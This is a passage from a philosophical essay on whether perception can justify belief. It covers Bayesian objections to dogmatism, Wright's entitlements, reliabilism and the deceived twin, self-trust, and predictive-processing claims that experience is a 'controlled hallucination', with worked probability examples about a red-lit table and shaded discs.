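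This is a problem for dogmatism because evidence that lowers the probability of a claim can hardly be the first thing to justify it. If the father is justified in denying the trick after he looks, he must have been justified before he looked. By closure, he is justified in believing that the table is red only if he is also justified in denying the trick. White concludes that the way something looks justifies a belief only for someone who has independent justification for denying such alternatives. McBride gets the same result with different figures, in which the probability of the trick rises from 0.167 to 0.25.

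*Probabilistic Anti-Dogmatism*, a 2025 course handout, retells White's example of a man called Jack who goes to sleep before someone draws one of three cards. Depending on the card, he will keep his hands, lose them and get fakes, or lose them and wake up with stumps. Before he looks under the sheet, he should be two-thirds confident that he doesn't have fake hands. When he looks and sees what appear to be hands, that rules out the stumps, and his confidence should drop to one half.

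The problem doesn't depend on the choice of numbers. Bayes' rule divides the prior of every hypothesis that guarantees a red look by the same number, the probability of a red look, which is less than one unless the look was already certain. In the shop, red tables were 20 times as probable as tricks beforehand and they are still 20 times as probable afterwards. The father's final confidence therefore depends heavily on how probable he thought the trick was before he looked. Here is what happens if the prior for a red table stays at 0.2:

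| Prior for the trick | Probability of a red table after looking | Probability of the trick after looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who at first thought the trick and a red table equally likely could not tell from the red look which was there. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, point out that philosophers have also used this argument against some reliabilists, because those reliabilists too allow people to learn from appearances without first having reason to think appearances reliable.

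Dogmatists have several replies. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, argues that White wrongly treats an experience and the belief that one is having it as if they worked the same way. The calculation starts from "the table looks red to me", which the father learns by attending to his own mind, but dogmatists think the experience directly supports "the table is red". Suppose the experience raises his confidence in a red table from 0.2 to 0.952 and leaves the proportions among the other possibilities unchanged. The trick made up one-eightieth of those possibilities, so its probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.0006. This works for somebody who never thinks about how the table looks. But once the father notices that it looks red, he has to rule out the possibilities in which it wouldn't, and the trick takes up the whole remaining 0.048. In Cohen's story he has noticed, since he mentions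 to his son how the table looks.

Nico Silins offers a reply that McBride (2017), in *Interim Review*, finds promising. Silins accepts that the father must already have justification for believing there is no trick, but denies that the father's belief about the table rests on it. Suppose everyone always has justification for believing that there is no largest prime number. Then nobody can become justified in believing that they have hands without already having justification for the belief about primes. But the belief about hands doesn't rest on arithmetic, so having one justification before another doesn't show that the second depends on the first.

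That is logically correct, but the comparison is weak. The father could become less sure about prime numbers and stay just as confident that the table is red, but he couldn't if he became less sure that the lighting was normal, as the table of figures shows. His confidence about the table therefore seems to depend partly on his confidence about the lighting.

McBride takes from Martin Davies the more radical idea that people needn't assign probabilities to claims they can't yet understand. Sophie has never thought of coloured spotlights, so perhaps she has no prior for them. Once she understands the possibility, she must be at least as confident that there is no trick as she is that the table is red. This reply could protect Sophie's justification but not the father's, because his son has just explained the possibility to him.

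Jehle and Weatherson offer another reply, which replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to one, so if the trick becomes more probable, its denial must become less so. Intuitionistic logic doesn't assume that every claim is either true or false. Smith (2017) explains in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism* that the result that causes the problem fails in the version of probability theory built on this logic. The same evidence can then make both a claim and its denial more probable. But a shopper looking at a table in ordinary light has no obvious reason to give up classical logic for claims about tables.

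McBride thinks dogmatism is still tenable, though he doesn't find any of the replies completely convincing. The replies may save the claim that an experience can justify a belief by itself, but none of them explains why the father should have started with a probability of 0.01 for the trick rather than 0.2.

### Assuming that the light is normal

As a fallback, White suggests that people may have a default justification for assuming that their senses are generally reliable. It would not come from experience, and it would last until they had some reason for doubt. Reliable senses seldom mislead people, so this would justify a low prior probability that a red lamp is making the table look red. People would be justified in the same perceptual beliefs as on Pryor's view, but the experience alone would no longer justify them.

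Crispin Wright had already developed such a theory. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, Wright (2004) proposes that people have entitlements, which are rights to rely on certain things without evidence. His main examples are what he calls cornerstones. A claim is a cornerstone for an area of thought if, without a right to accept it, a person couldn't rationally claim a right to any belief in that area. The claim that there is an external world is a cornerstone for all beliefs about our surroundings. The claim that this table isn't white under red light is a much more local cornerstone. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright (2014) begins with Wittgenstein's comparison of such propositions to hinges, which have to stay put if a door is to turn.

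Wright thinks that evidence supports a belief only against a background of other information. He gives the example of waking to a brightness outside his bedroom window. Whether it is evidence for a full moon or a car's headlight depends on what he knows about the phase of the moon and the position of the room. Likewise, the look of the table supports "it's red" only if the father may assume that the light is normal. He is entitled to assume this, though he has done nothing to earn it. (Wright calls this "welfare-state" epistemology.)

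The view explains what is wrong with Cohen's argument without giving up closure. The father may well be justified in believing both that the table is red and that there is no trick. But he needed a right to the second claim before the table's appearance could support the first, so he can't acquire that right by arguing from the first to the second. Wright says that the justification fails to transmit. He says the same of G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, which begins "Here is a hand". The view also explains the drug trial. Once the father learns that he has an even chance of seeing inverted colours, he loses his right to assume that his vision is working, and the table's appearance stops supporting his belief.

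The explanation is convincing, but it requires people to have these rights. One worry, the leaching problem, is that knowledge can hardly be more secure than what it rests on. If the table is red, there is no trick, so the father can't rationally be more confident that the table is red than that there is no trick. If he has no evidence against the trick, the risk that he is wrong about it seems to spread to his belief about the table. *Epistemic Entitlement and the Leaching Problem* (2016) asks how justified belief and knowledge could rest on something less secure. In *Epistemic Entitlement, Epistemic Risk and Leaching*, Moretti and Wright (2022) give the worry a precise Bayesian form and offer two responses in defense of entitlement.

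The alchemy problem is the opposite one. *On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that the theory makes it too easy to turn a mere right to accept something into justification for believing it. The father is at first entitled to assume that there is no trick. He looks at the table, gains evidence that it is red, and deduces that there is no trick. He now seems to have evidence for what he could previously only assume. Wright needs to block this last step, and according to the paper, it is doubtful that he has.

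Other critics object that entitlement is merely practical. People may have to take some things for granted to find out anything, but this doesn't make those things likely to be true. I think this is the most serious objection. The assumption that a crystal ball works also fits the definition of a cornerstone, since anyone without a right to it couldn't rationally claim a right to any belief they got from the ball. We can dismiss the gazer because we have plenty of evidence that crystal balls don't work, but we got that evidence by using our eyes.

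### Reliable vision and the deceived twin

Alvin Goldman's reliabilism avoids this difficulty by making the difference between eyes and crystal balls a matter of fact. Suppose 0.2 and 0.01 are the actual proportions of red tables and tricks in the shops the father visits. Out of every 210 tables that look red to him, 200 are red, so the beliefs he forms this way are true about 95% of the time, and a reliabilist can call them justified. Neither he nor Sophie needs to know this or have a view about the lamps.

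Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues that reliabilism offers a promising solution to the problem of the priors, the question of which starting probabilities are reasonable. One could say, for example, that the father's low prior for the trick is reasonable if he acquired it in a way that usually gives accurate priors.

The best-known objection to reliabilism is about a deceived twin. Imagine someone who has had all the same experiences as the father since birth, but only because a demon produced them. There is no table in front of him, but he has the same thoughts about the shop and believes just as carefully that the table is red. Since nearly all his perceptual beliefs are false, simple reliabilism implies that this one is unjustified. But it is hard to see what he has done less reasonably than the father. The viewer in the mine could at least find the lamp on the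 floor, whereas the twin could check the lamps, carry the table to a window and ask everyone in the shop, and every check would seem to confirm that the table is red.

Pryor believes that our experiences would justify our perceptual beliefs however unreliable those experiences were, though he doesn't argue for this. On his view the twin is as justified as the father. Wright's theory seems to give the same result, since the twin has no more reason than the father to suspect that anything is wrong.

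Goldman replied in 1986 by proposing that we judge a process by its reliability in "normal worlds", roughly those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Vision is reliable there, so the twin's belief is justified on this view. The problem is that what counts as normal then depends on our general beliefs, which come largely from perception. In 1988 he gave another reply, distinguishing strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from a weak kind, which a person can have by being blameless. The father has both kinds and the twin has only the weak one. This seems to me the better reply, because it lets us say both that the twin is reasonable and that something has gone badly wrong with his beliefs. But accepting it means admitting that reliability isn't all we mean by "justified".

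Even if reliabilism is true, it doesn't give the father much to say to his son. Wright complains that it only points to the happy possibility that our faculties are reliable, and doesn't put anyone in a position to claim that they are. The father and the twin can each say, correctly, that if his own vision is reliable, he knows that the table is red.

Cohen's argument also seems acceptable under reliabilism. The father correctly infers that there is no trick whenever the table is red, which is about 200 times in 210. But he would draw the same conclusion in the ten cases that are tricks, so his method is highly accurate overall even though it can't detect any of them.

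### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa tried to keep what is attractive in reliabilism while asking more of people who reflect. *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright, 2011) quotes a dilemma he saw in this. If people must know that a source is reliable before it can give them knowledge, they face the problem of the criterion again. Without this requirement, they could bootstrap, using beliefs they got from a source to conclude that the source is reliable, which Sosa considered "clearly unacceptable".

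He therefore distinguished animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief that the person formed reliably. If the table is red and the father's colour vision is good, he has animal knowledge that it is red. For reflective knowledge, the father also needs a coherent set of beliefs, including beliefs about how reliable his sources are. He might understand, for instance, that he sees colours well in daylight and badly under tinted lamps, and that this shop has ordinary lighting.

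Cohen and James Van Cleve object that this still makes knowledge too easy. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person could use a circular track record to gain animal knowledge that perception is reliable. Adding that belief to the person's other beliefs would make them more coherent, which would turn the animal knowledge into reflective knowledge. The reasoning would be the same as before, except that it would produce each kind of knowledge at a different point.

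I think the objection shows that it matters how the father formed his view of his eyesight. He may have taken coloured things out of shops and looked at them in daylight, or merely noted that whatever looked red to him was red. Either way, he could end up with the same coherent beliefs, but only the first method could have revealed a fault in his eyesight. Sosa is right that the father would be better off with a view of his own reliability, but coherence alone doesn't make that view a good one.

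### Trusting oneself and trusting other people

Fricker's *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* (2014) sets out Richard Foley's view that no theory can remove the need for self-trust. Foley holds that any argument for the reliability of our faculties has to use them, as the track-record argument for the senses does. Fricker finds this plausible, though she notes that the idea of proving perception reliable without using it isn't incoherent.

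Foley thinks the best anyone can do is examine their beliefs and methods as carefully as possible. If these fit together and survive the person's own criticism, the person is rational to hold them. He accepts that this involves an element of faith. He also accepts that a brain in a vat could meet this standard and be wrong about nearly everything, which means the deceived twin can be rational too.

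People must be permitted to use their faculties before they can examine them. Fricker finds an argument for this in Foley's discussion. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and nobody can form beliefs without using their faculties, so people who want to have beliefs at all are permitted to use them. She stresses that this permission is weak, since it means only that using one's faculties isn't wrong and gives no positive reason to think them reliable. Linda Zagzebski makes the stronger claim that either self-trust is one of our reasons or we have no reasons at all.

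The argument helps explain why people may start by trusting their eyes but not a fuel gauge or a crystal ball, because they can do without the gauge and the ball. It doesn't settle the case of the table, because although the father can't stop using his faculties, he can easily wait to decide what colour the table is until he has looked at the lamps. Fricker also thinks Foley is too confident that careful reflection will end well. Foley discusses studies in which people make systematic reasoning errors, and concludes that we must and can learn to do better. But someone who studies their own faculties might find good reason not to trust them.

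Foley and Zagzebski both argue that people who trust themselves must also trust others. If I trust my faculties without proof, and other people have much the same faculties, it seems inconsistent to give their beliefs no initial trust. Suppose the shop assistant believes that the table is white. Foley would distinguish three attitudes the father could take. An epistemic egotist never takes anyone's word for anything. An egoist accepts the assistant's opinion only with evidence that the assistant is good at judging such things. A universalist, whose position Foley defends, gives the opinion some weight from the start unless there is a reason not to.

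Fricker denies that self-trust commits anyone to this. On her account, people use their own faculties to learn that many of the people around them can be trusted on particular subjects. They needn't compare these people with themselves. Even if the father thought his own colour vision was poor, he might trust the assistant because the assistant works under those lamps every day. Fricker adds that he should give up a firm opinion for another person's only when he has positive evidence that the other person is more expert.

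The argument for using one's own faculties also supports her. The father can't form any beliefs without using his own mind, but he can do without the assistant's opinion, so the permission doesn't obviously extend to strangers. A defender of Foley could reply that nobody can do entirely without other people, since children learn words such as "red" from adults long before they can judge who is reliable. Fricker herself regards pure egotism as nearly incoherent. Some trust in others is therefore practically unavoidable, but this doesn't establish a duty to trust everyone by default.

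So far self-trust has meant relying on faculties such as sight and memory. Katherine Dormandy thinks it involves more. We rely on a shelf when we put books on it and would be worse off if it fell. When we trust a friend, we also suppose that the friend cares about us or our needs, and we expect a reasonable effort. We might feel betrayed if the friend didn't try, but we can't reasonably feel betrayed by a shelf or an eye.

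Dormandy argues that people can trust themselves in this fuller sense. When they try to find something out, they rely on themselves as whole persons, not just on their faculties. They can care about getting the answer right and hold themselves to standards in looking for it, and she thinks they are better at gaining knowledge when they do. In the shop, a father who merely relied on his eyes would accept that the table was red, but one who trusted himself in Dormandy's sense would expect himself to check the lamps, at least once his son had asked about them.

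She argues, in part, that trust between people works better than mere reliance, because people tend to try harder when they know someone trusts them. Something similar plausibly happens when people hold themselves to a standard, which would make them more likely to catch mistakes that a second look can reveal. But it wouldn't make their eyes more accurate or help the deceived twin, who could check every lamp in the shop and find nothing wrong.

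## A brain that studies itself and finds that it constructs its world

The father in the furniture shop could learn a lot about his eyesight from science, including what it assumes about light. But the scientists who discovered this had to look at instruments, volunteers and sometimes living brains. If their results implied that perception is a poor guide to the world, the results would also cast doubt on the observations they were based on. Predictive processing has revived this old problem, because some of its supporters conclude that the brain makes everything people experience.

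### From a prediction to a percept

Thompson explains the theory with an example from the philosopher Alva Noë, in which someone gropes for a flashlight during a power cut and stubs a toe on the furniture. Suppose she remembers a chest of drawers 200 cm from her bed, so her brain predicts that her feet will meet only carpet for that distance. Her toe hits wood after what feels like 150 cm. The mismatch between the predicted and actual signals is the prediction error, here 50 cm.

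How far she should move the chest on her mental map depends on how well she remembers the room and how well she can judge distance in the dark. The theory measures this by precision, which is one divided by the variance of a prediction or a signal. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best revision is

new estimate = prediction + error × precision of signal / (precision of signal + precision of prediction)

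If her memory is typically off by 20 cm and her sense of distance by 10 cm, the precisions are 1/400 and 1/100, so she should correct for 80% of the error and place the chest at 160 cm. If she has been turning round in the dark and her sense of distance is typically off by 40 cm, she should correct for only 20% and place it at 190 cm. Her brain also has to estimate these precisions. If it greatly overrates the precision of its prediction, it will hardly change the map, however often she hits the chest.

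She could also remove the error by pushing the chest back to where she expected it. *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (Clark, 2019) describes these as two ways to get predictions right: having the right model of the world, or changing the world to fit the model. The theory explains all movement this way. To reach for the flashlight, the brain predicts what the arm would feel on the way there, and the arm moves until those sensations arrive. Some actions mainly collect information, as when a chicken bobs its head to judge depth or someone entering a dark room flips the light switch.

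Tiehen's paper, also called *Perception as Controlled Hallucination*, describes how, on this theory, signals travel between two neighbouring stages of the visual system. The higher stage predicts what the lower one should receive. If the prediction is right, the lower stage sends nothing back. If it is wrong, the lower stage sends only what the prediction missed, and the higher stage revises its probabilities and predicts again. This saves effort as image compression does when it leaves out a black pixel surrounded by black pixels. Over months and years, the same errors also change the priors that the predictions come from.

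The evidence that brains exchange predictions and errors in this way is weaker than the evidence that people rely on priors, and Tiehen mentions critics who make this point. The philosophical problem remains even if the details are wrong, because it arises for any theory in which perception relies on an internal model.

### Hearing a song in white noise

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has done much to popularize the phrase "controlled hallucination". Coyne (2022), in *Hallucination everywhere*, lists it among the main propositions of Seth's book *Being You*. Seth means that the content of experience comes largely from the brain's predictions, while sensory signals keep those predictions tied to the world. Clark agrees that expectations contribute most to experience, though he sometimes prefers to reverse the phrase and call hallucination "uncontrolled perception".

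One of Clark's favourite pieces of evidence is an experiment in which people listened for the faint onset of Bing Crosby singing *White Christmas*. A substantial number heard it, although the recording contained only white noise. Another example is sine-wave speech, a stripped-down recording of a spoken sentence that sounds like beeps and whistles at first. Once people have heard the original sentence, they clearly hear words when the recording is replayed.

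Clark asks whether listeners hear what is really there when they hear the beeps or when they hear the sentence, and thinks there is no good answer. But part of the answer seems clear enough. Somebody spoke that sentence and an engineer made the beeps from it, whereas nobody was singing in the white noise. Clark himself says that the model with words in it reaches further into the causes of the sound. The same mechanism can therefore reveal a real sentence or produce an imaginary song, and listeners may be unable to tell from the experience alone which it has done. (Experiments on imagery test how well people can tell such cases apart.)

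Some supporters get from the theory to the slogan by arguing that people perceive only the brain's best hypothesis about the world, and so never perceive the world directly. Tiehen replies that perceiving something indirectly is still perceiving it. Descartes and Locke thought that people perceive objects through ideas in the mind, but this didn't commit them to saying that everyone hallucinates.

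Tiehen nevertheless thinks the slogan could be literally true. He starts from a case by the philosopher H. P. Grice, in which a device stimulates a woman's brain so that she seems to see a clock on a shelf. A clock really is there, so her experience is accurate, but the clock isn't causing the experience, so she doesn't see it. Philosophers call this a veridical hallucination. According to predictive processing, when the higher stage correctly predicts a clock, the lower stage sends it nothing. Tiehen holds that a cause must produce its effect through some physical process, such as a transfer of energy. If so, the clock often doesn't cause the experience in ordinary vision either, and much of what people call seeing is veridical hallucination.

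On a rival account of causation, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. In ordinary vision, if someone took the clock away, the prediction would fail, an error signal would go up to the higher stage, and the experience would change. Grice's woman would still seem to see a clock. When we decide whether to trust an experience, it matters more that the experience would change in this way than that energy reached the higher stage. If a night watchman phones only when something is wrong, a silent phone is good evidence that the building is safe, as long as he is awake. So even if Tiehen is right about the word "hallucination", ordinary vision can still be trustworthy in a way that the woman's experience isn't.

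### The theory turned on its own evidence

*Brain, Mind, World* (Zahavi, 2018) discusses several other writers who draw more sceptical conclusions. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger says that the evening sky has no colour and that its apricot pink belongs to the brain's model of it. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy holds that a strict boundary separates the brain from the causes of its signals, so that even one's own body is as hidden as a distant galaxy. The neuroscientist Chris Frith says that people perceive their brain's model of the world, and that what matters is whether this model works.

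Zahavi finds the same ideas and the problem with them in the nineteenth century. Helmholtz thought that a sensation is a sign of its cause and need not resemble it, just as a word need not resemble what it names. The German philosopher Friedrich Albert Lange accepted this and applied it to the sense organs. In 1866 he pointed out that people know the eye, the optic nerve and the brain only through the senses. If visual images are products of the mind, then the eye that supposedly explains them is also a product of the mind.

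In 2026 Thompson brought a similar charge against Seth's slogan: if reality is a hallucination, then so is the theory that says so. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. By observing brains, scientists have learned that the brain constructs everything people perceive.
2. What the brain constructs is no guide to what exists outside the model.
3. The brains that scientists observe are among the things they perceive.
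4. So their observations are no guide to what brains are like, and they have no good reason to believe the first step.

Any view undermines itself in this way if accepting it removes the evidence for it. Suppose a newspaper reports that everything it prints is invented. A reader who believes the report loses the only reason for believing it, but the newspaper may still print nothing but inventions. The argument shows that a view has lost its support, but not that it is false.

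A sceptic can try to use this to advantage. Bertrand Russell argued that trusting the senses leads to physics, and that physics shows the world to be unlike what the senses present. So if the senses are right, they are wrong, and therefore they are wrong. Someone who argues like this needs to trust perception only for the sake of argument, but can then conclude only that perception misleads us. The sceptic can't also claim that the brain builds models, because that claim depends on the evidence the sceptic has rejected.

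Zahavi poses a dilemma. If the brain is a construct, the theory explains constructs by appealing to another construct. If it isn't, the theory must explain why the brain is the one object that people perceive as it really is. He considers several replies. Evolution might have given people accurate perceptions, but the theory of evolution depends on perception too. (Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, argues that evolution favours useful perceptions rather than true ones.) Scientists can check each other's work, but they perceive other scientists just as they perceive brains. And admitting that science is fallible doesn't explain how people who hold that nobody perceives the world can confidently describe it.

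Thompson has another objection, which doesn't depend on circularity. He allows that predictive processing may be a useful framework for studying what the brain does. But he thinks it is a mistake to identify a person's experience with the contents of the brain's model, because the whole animal does the perceiving. He compares this mistake to thinking that flying happens inside a bird's wings. He may well be right, but a whole animal can also be wrong about what is around it, so his objection doesn't settle whether we can trust our perceptions.

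### Marking the office on the map

The argument's second step is weak. The viewer of the shaded disc in sunlight relies on a construct that is usually accurate, so a percept can be a good guide to the world even though the brain constructed it. If the theory says only that brains build often accurate models, scientists can use their own models to study brains and learn that the theory is true.

A realist can then answer the puzzle about the brain's existence by distinguishing the brain from its representation. The brain in a neuroscientist's skull produces a model that includes a representation of the brain, but that representation doesn't produce the model. The puzzle arises only if one uses the word "brain" for both. Similarly, surveyors who map a city can mark their own office on the map, but the office on the map doesn't draw anything, and the surveyors didn't have to exist on paper before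 they could start work.

This also answers Zahavi's question about why the brain should be an exception, because the realist doesn't make it one. The neuroscientist represents both brains and hammers, and both exist whether or not anyone represents them. Zahavi says his objections apply mainly to those who think people perceive only representations, and less to other readings of predictive processing. He cites Clark as someone who thinks the brain's processing opens people to the world rather than shutting them off from it.

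A map can put the office in the wrong street, and scientists' picture of the brain can be wrong too, so they check it by several methods that could disagree. They can record activity at the back of the brain while someone looks at a pattern, find out what people can no longer see after an injury there, and stimulate the same area and ask whether the person sees flashes of light. Agreement among the results is good evidence, like the dipstick's agreement with the fuel gauge, but somebody has to use perception to read every result, so Alston's problem with the goldfinch returns. The realist's reply shows that studying brains raises no special difficulty, but it doesn't prove that perception is reliable in general.

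### Westerhoff's circle

Westerhoff, in *"Reality is a controlled hallucination" is not incoherent*, replied to Thompson in the same year with a different defence. He separates two problems. The first is about existence: the brain has to exist before the world-model it produces, yet it belongs to the world inside that model. The second is about knowledge: if everything people know about the brain is part of the fantasy, they seem to have no reason to trust that knowledge. He proposes to stop assuming that theories describe a world beyond the model. In his view, people know the tables and brains in the model, and a theory is a model for intervening rather than a description.

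On this view, a neurologist's claim that damage to one part of the brain will cause blindness is something to act on, and it is good if it guides treatment and prediction well. It isn't meant to describe the brain as it is in itself, so the argument against the theory doesn't undermine the claim. But the theory can then no longer show that the real world is hidden behind a hallucination, because that would also be a description of how things are.

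Westerhoff (2022), in *The non-existence of the real world*, accepts this and goes further. He argues that everything around us depends on the brain, which depends on its parts, down to the fundamental particles. But particles belong to the world around us, so they depend on the brain, and nothing in this circle is more basic than the rest. He compares it to M. C. Escher's *Print Gallery*, in which the eye moves from a picture to the gallery where the picture hangs, then back into the picture. He grants that the view is self-refuting if something has to be fundamental, but he denies that anything is.

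People can still make mistakes in a world their brains construct. Someone who sees the Empire State Building expects to be able to walk to Grand Central Station in under twenty minutes, and someone who is only remembering it generally doesn't. Hallucinated water won't quench a waking person's thirst. Westerhoff thinks these relations among experiences are enough to tell perception from hallucination, without comparing either with an outside world.

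Aitken (2022), in *An Appearance–Reality Distinction in an Unreal World*, asks how the brain's own processes fit into a world made only of appearances. According to Westerhoff, people never experience the processes that produce their perceptions. If there are only appearances, processes that never appear seem to reintroduce an outside world. Westerhoff answers that nobody sees subatomic particles either. People assume both to explain what they experience, and these explanations are part of the model the brain constructs.

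That answer is consistent, but it makes it hard to see where he disagrees with the realist. The woman in the dark stubbed her toe on a chest that nobody was perceiving or expected to be there. If Westerhoff can say that the unperceived chest explains her pain, he accepts most of what the realist believes. He denies only that the chest exists independently of everyone's representations. He thinks the claim that it does explains nothing, and that we should reject such claims as we would reject the suggestion that there are moons of blue cheese too far away to observe. A realist will say the comparison is unfair because independent objects, unlike the moons, are supposed to explain why predictions keep failing in such an orderly way.

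The choice affects how much a mind can prove about itself. Aitken reports that for Westerhoff an ordinary perception counts as veridical if it coheres with other experiences, agrees with what other people perceive and leads to successful action. The deceived twin's perception of a table could pass all three tests. Westerhoff makes it easier to show that perception is reliable, partly by lowering the standard. Westerhoff also says that other people exist within the model, and that we can't settle whether they have an inner life if that means leaving the model. If so, their agreement is less independent than it looks, because it comes from the same model as the perception it supports.

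### Tables made of bits

The philosopher David Chalmers offers another way to say that a constructed world needn't be false. In *Reality+*, he argues that things in virtual worlds, which are interactive spaces generated by a computer, can be perfectly real. His argument relies on structuralism, the view that science describes how things are related and what they do, but not what they are made of at the deepest level. Physics describes how an electron responds to a magnet, for example. If physicists discovered that the universe runs on a computer, electrons would still exist, and physicists would have learned that they consist of bits.

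The same reasoning could show that most of the deceived twin's beliefs are true. Suppose the demon keeps a complete record of a table that determines how the table will look under each lamp, how heavy it will feel, and where it will be tomorrow. Something then affects the twin's experience in every way a table would. On Chalmers's view, the twin is right that there is a table and wrong, at most, about what tables are made of. This argument is much weaker if the demon keeps no record and invents each experience as needed.

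That condition limits how far Chalmers's reply applies to the controlled hallucination. The brain's model of a room is far too sparse to be the room. The woman's brain placed the chest at 200 cm, but her toe hit it at 150. If the chest had existed only in her model, her toe would have met carpet there, so the chest had a structure that her model lacked. The reply supports the idea that a world might be artificial and still real, but it gives no reason to think that a brain contains one.

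It also doesn't show that people's models match the structure of whatever lies outside them. Westerhoff says the two might match by accident, but that relying on this would be like planning one's finances around a lottery win. A realist needn't rely on luck. If things outside the brain cause its signals, and the brain revises its model when it predicts those signals wrongly, the model should come to match some of the structure of those things. How much it matches depends on which errors the brain can detect.

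### When 9 to 1 turns into 81 to 1

A brain could also go wrong by letting its percepts confirm the assumptions that produced them. Suppose a visitor sees the shaded disc in a room with a single hidden lamp, and thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the lamp is overhead. As before, bumps and dents are equally common, and the bright top fits a bump lit from above as well as a dent lit from below, so the likelihood ratio is 1:

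9/1 × 1 = 9/1

The odds that the disc is a bump are therefore 9 to 1, and the visitor sees a bump. So far there is no mistake. But now the visitor reasons, "That is clearly a bump, and it is bright at the top, so the lamp must be overhead." If the visitor treats the look of the disc as new evidence worth 9 to 1, the odds of an overhead lamp become

9/1 × 9/1 = 81/1

The probability has risen from 90% to almost 99%, although the image gave no information about where the lamp is. It rose because the visitor counted the same prior odds of 9 to 1 twice. The error grows with the next disc, because the visitor will interpret it using prior odds of 81 to 1 and then count those twice as well.

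| Discs seen | Correct odds of an overhead lamp | Odds if each percept counts as new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 6,561 to 1 |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | about 43 million to 1 |

The visitor would become just as certain if the lamp were on the floor. Roxanne made the same mistake with the fuel gauge, but the visitor's is harder to notice. Roxanne could see that she was comparing the gauge with itself, while the visitor just sees a bump and can't tell from the experience how much of it came from the prior.

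We can avoid the mistake by dividing the odds after looking by the odds before, which shows how much the signal added. Here 9 divided by 9 is 1, so the look of the disc adds nothing to the case for an overhead lamp. A percept can support a prior when the signal favours one possibility over another. If the visitor feels the disc with a finger that is right nine times in ten, and it feels like a bump, the odds do rise to 81 to 1, because the second 9 comes from touch.

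A brain that followed Bayes' rule exactly would never make this mistake, because it would use each signal only once. But a person deciding what to believe starts from the finished percept and usually can't tell which part of it came from the senses.

### Jill's fear

The philosopher Susanna Siegel is interested in cases where the assumption behind an experience is a bad one. In one, Jill is afraid that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her fear makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes this as confirmation. In another case, from history, some early microscope users believed that sperm cells contained tiny embryos and reported seeing the embryos when they looked at the cells.

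Siegel argues that such influences can make an experience less able to justify a belief. On her view, an experience can result from something like an inference, and we can assess it as reasonable or unreasonable, as we do a belief. If Jill had reasoned from her fear to the conclusion that Jack was angry, she would have gained no support for it. It would be odd if she gained some because her fear first made him look angry to her.

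This is a serious problem for Pryor's view that the way things look justifies a belief until there is reason to doubt it. Jill doesn't know that her fear has affected how Jack looks, so she seems to have no reason to doubt what she sees. Pryor could say that she is justified but unlucky, though probability theory supports Siegel. If Jill's fear would make Jack look angry whether or not he was, his angry look is equally likely either way and should not make her more confident. If she begins with odds of 9 to 1 that he is angry because she is afraid, and the look takes her to 81 to 1, she has counted her fear twice, and she had no good reason for the original odds.

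Siegel's cases are bad because of where the expectation came from, not simply because a belief affected perception. A radiologist's expectations also affect perception, but years of checked diagnoses have shaped them, so the radiologist sees a tumour where a student sees a grey smudge.

Paweł Gładziejewski, a philosopher who defends a more optimistic account of predictive processing, agrees that a percept is only as well justified as the model that produces it. He imagines two people who see the same shaded disc differently because one expects light from above and the other from below. Each has drawn a reasonable conclusion from their own assumptions, and neither can show from this experience alone that the other is wrong.

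But he thinks the brain can improve the assumptions. The activity of cells in the retina isn't yet a claim about the world, so a theory about the world can't bias it. It depends on what is out there, just as the radio waves that reach a telescope don't change with what astronomers believe. People can move what they are looking at and check whether its colour, edges and shape move together, as they should if they belong to one object. If the brain keeps revising its model to reduce its errors, its assumptions should come to depend less on where it started and more on the signals.

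Adams, Graf and Ernst showed in 2004 that the preference for light from above can change in this way. They let people feel shapes as well as see them, and after touch had repeatedly contradicted the shading, people began to see the shading differently. Such learning could also bring two people to agree. Suppose the lamp in a room is overhead, and one visitor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is, while the other starts with odds of 1 to 9. Both then touch three discs with bright tops. Each disc feels like a bump, which multiplies each visitor's odds that the lamp is overhead by 9.

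| Discs touched | Odds of an overhead lamp, first visitor | Odds of an overhead lamp, second visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 1 | 81 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 729 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 6,561 to 1 | 81 to 1 |

The second visitor is now nearly 99% sure of something that seemed unlikely at first. Gładziejewski suggests that percepts are fully justified when they rest on priors that learners in the same surroundings would eventually settle on. Jill's experience would fail that test, because someone who had learned from Jack's actual behaviour would not expect him to be angry. Gładziejewski leaves open whether his theory can account for everything Siegel says about such cases, but the two views are closer than they look, since Siegel asks whether an expectation had a reasonable origin and he explains how one with a poor origin could still come to deserve trust.

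Gładziejewski admits that this can't expose a perfect deception. The deceived twin receives the same signals as the father and learns from them just as carefully, so he considers their percepts equally justified. Learning makes a model more accurate if the signals come from the world in the ordinary way, but perception can't establish that they do.

Touch corrected the visitors because it didn't depend on what they expected to feel. In ordinary life, learning also depends on whether the brain gives errors enough weight and whether the person does anything that could produce them. Jill might be so sure of Jack's anger that she dismisses his friendly remarks as sarcasm. She might avoid him and get no new signals from him. Or she might greet him so coldly that he becomes angry. Her prediction would then be correct and her error would shrink, although she had no good reason for the prediction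 when she made it.

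## Organisms selected for survival and not for true perception

A brain can learn only from errors it can detect, and its ability to detect them comes largely from natural selection. Many vision scientists see this as a reason to trust perception. They argue that animals that saw a cliff or a predator where it really was left more offspring than animals that didn't, so their descendants should see the world much as it is. Prakash and colleagues quote a standard textbook in which Stephen Palmer argues that vision is useful precisely because it is so accurate.

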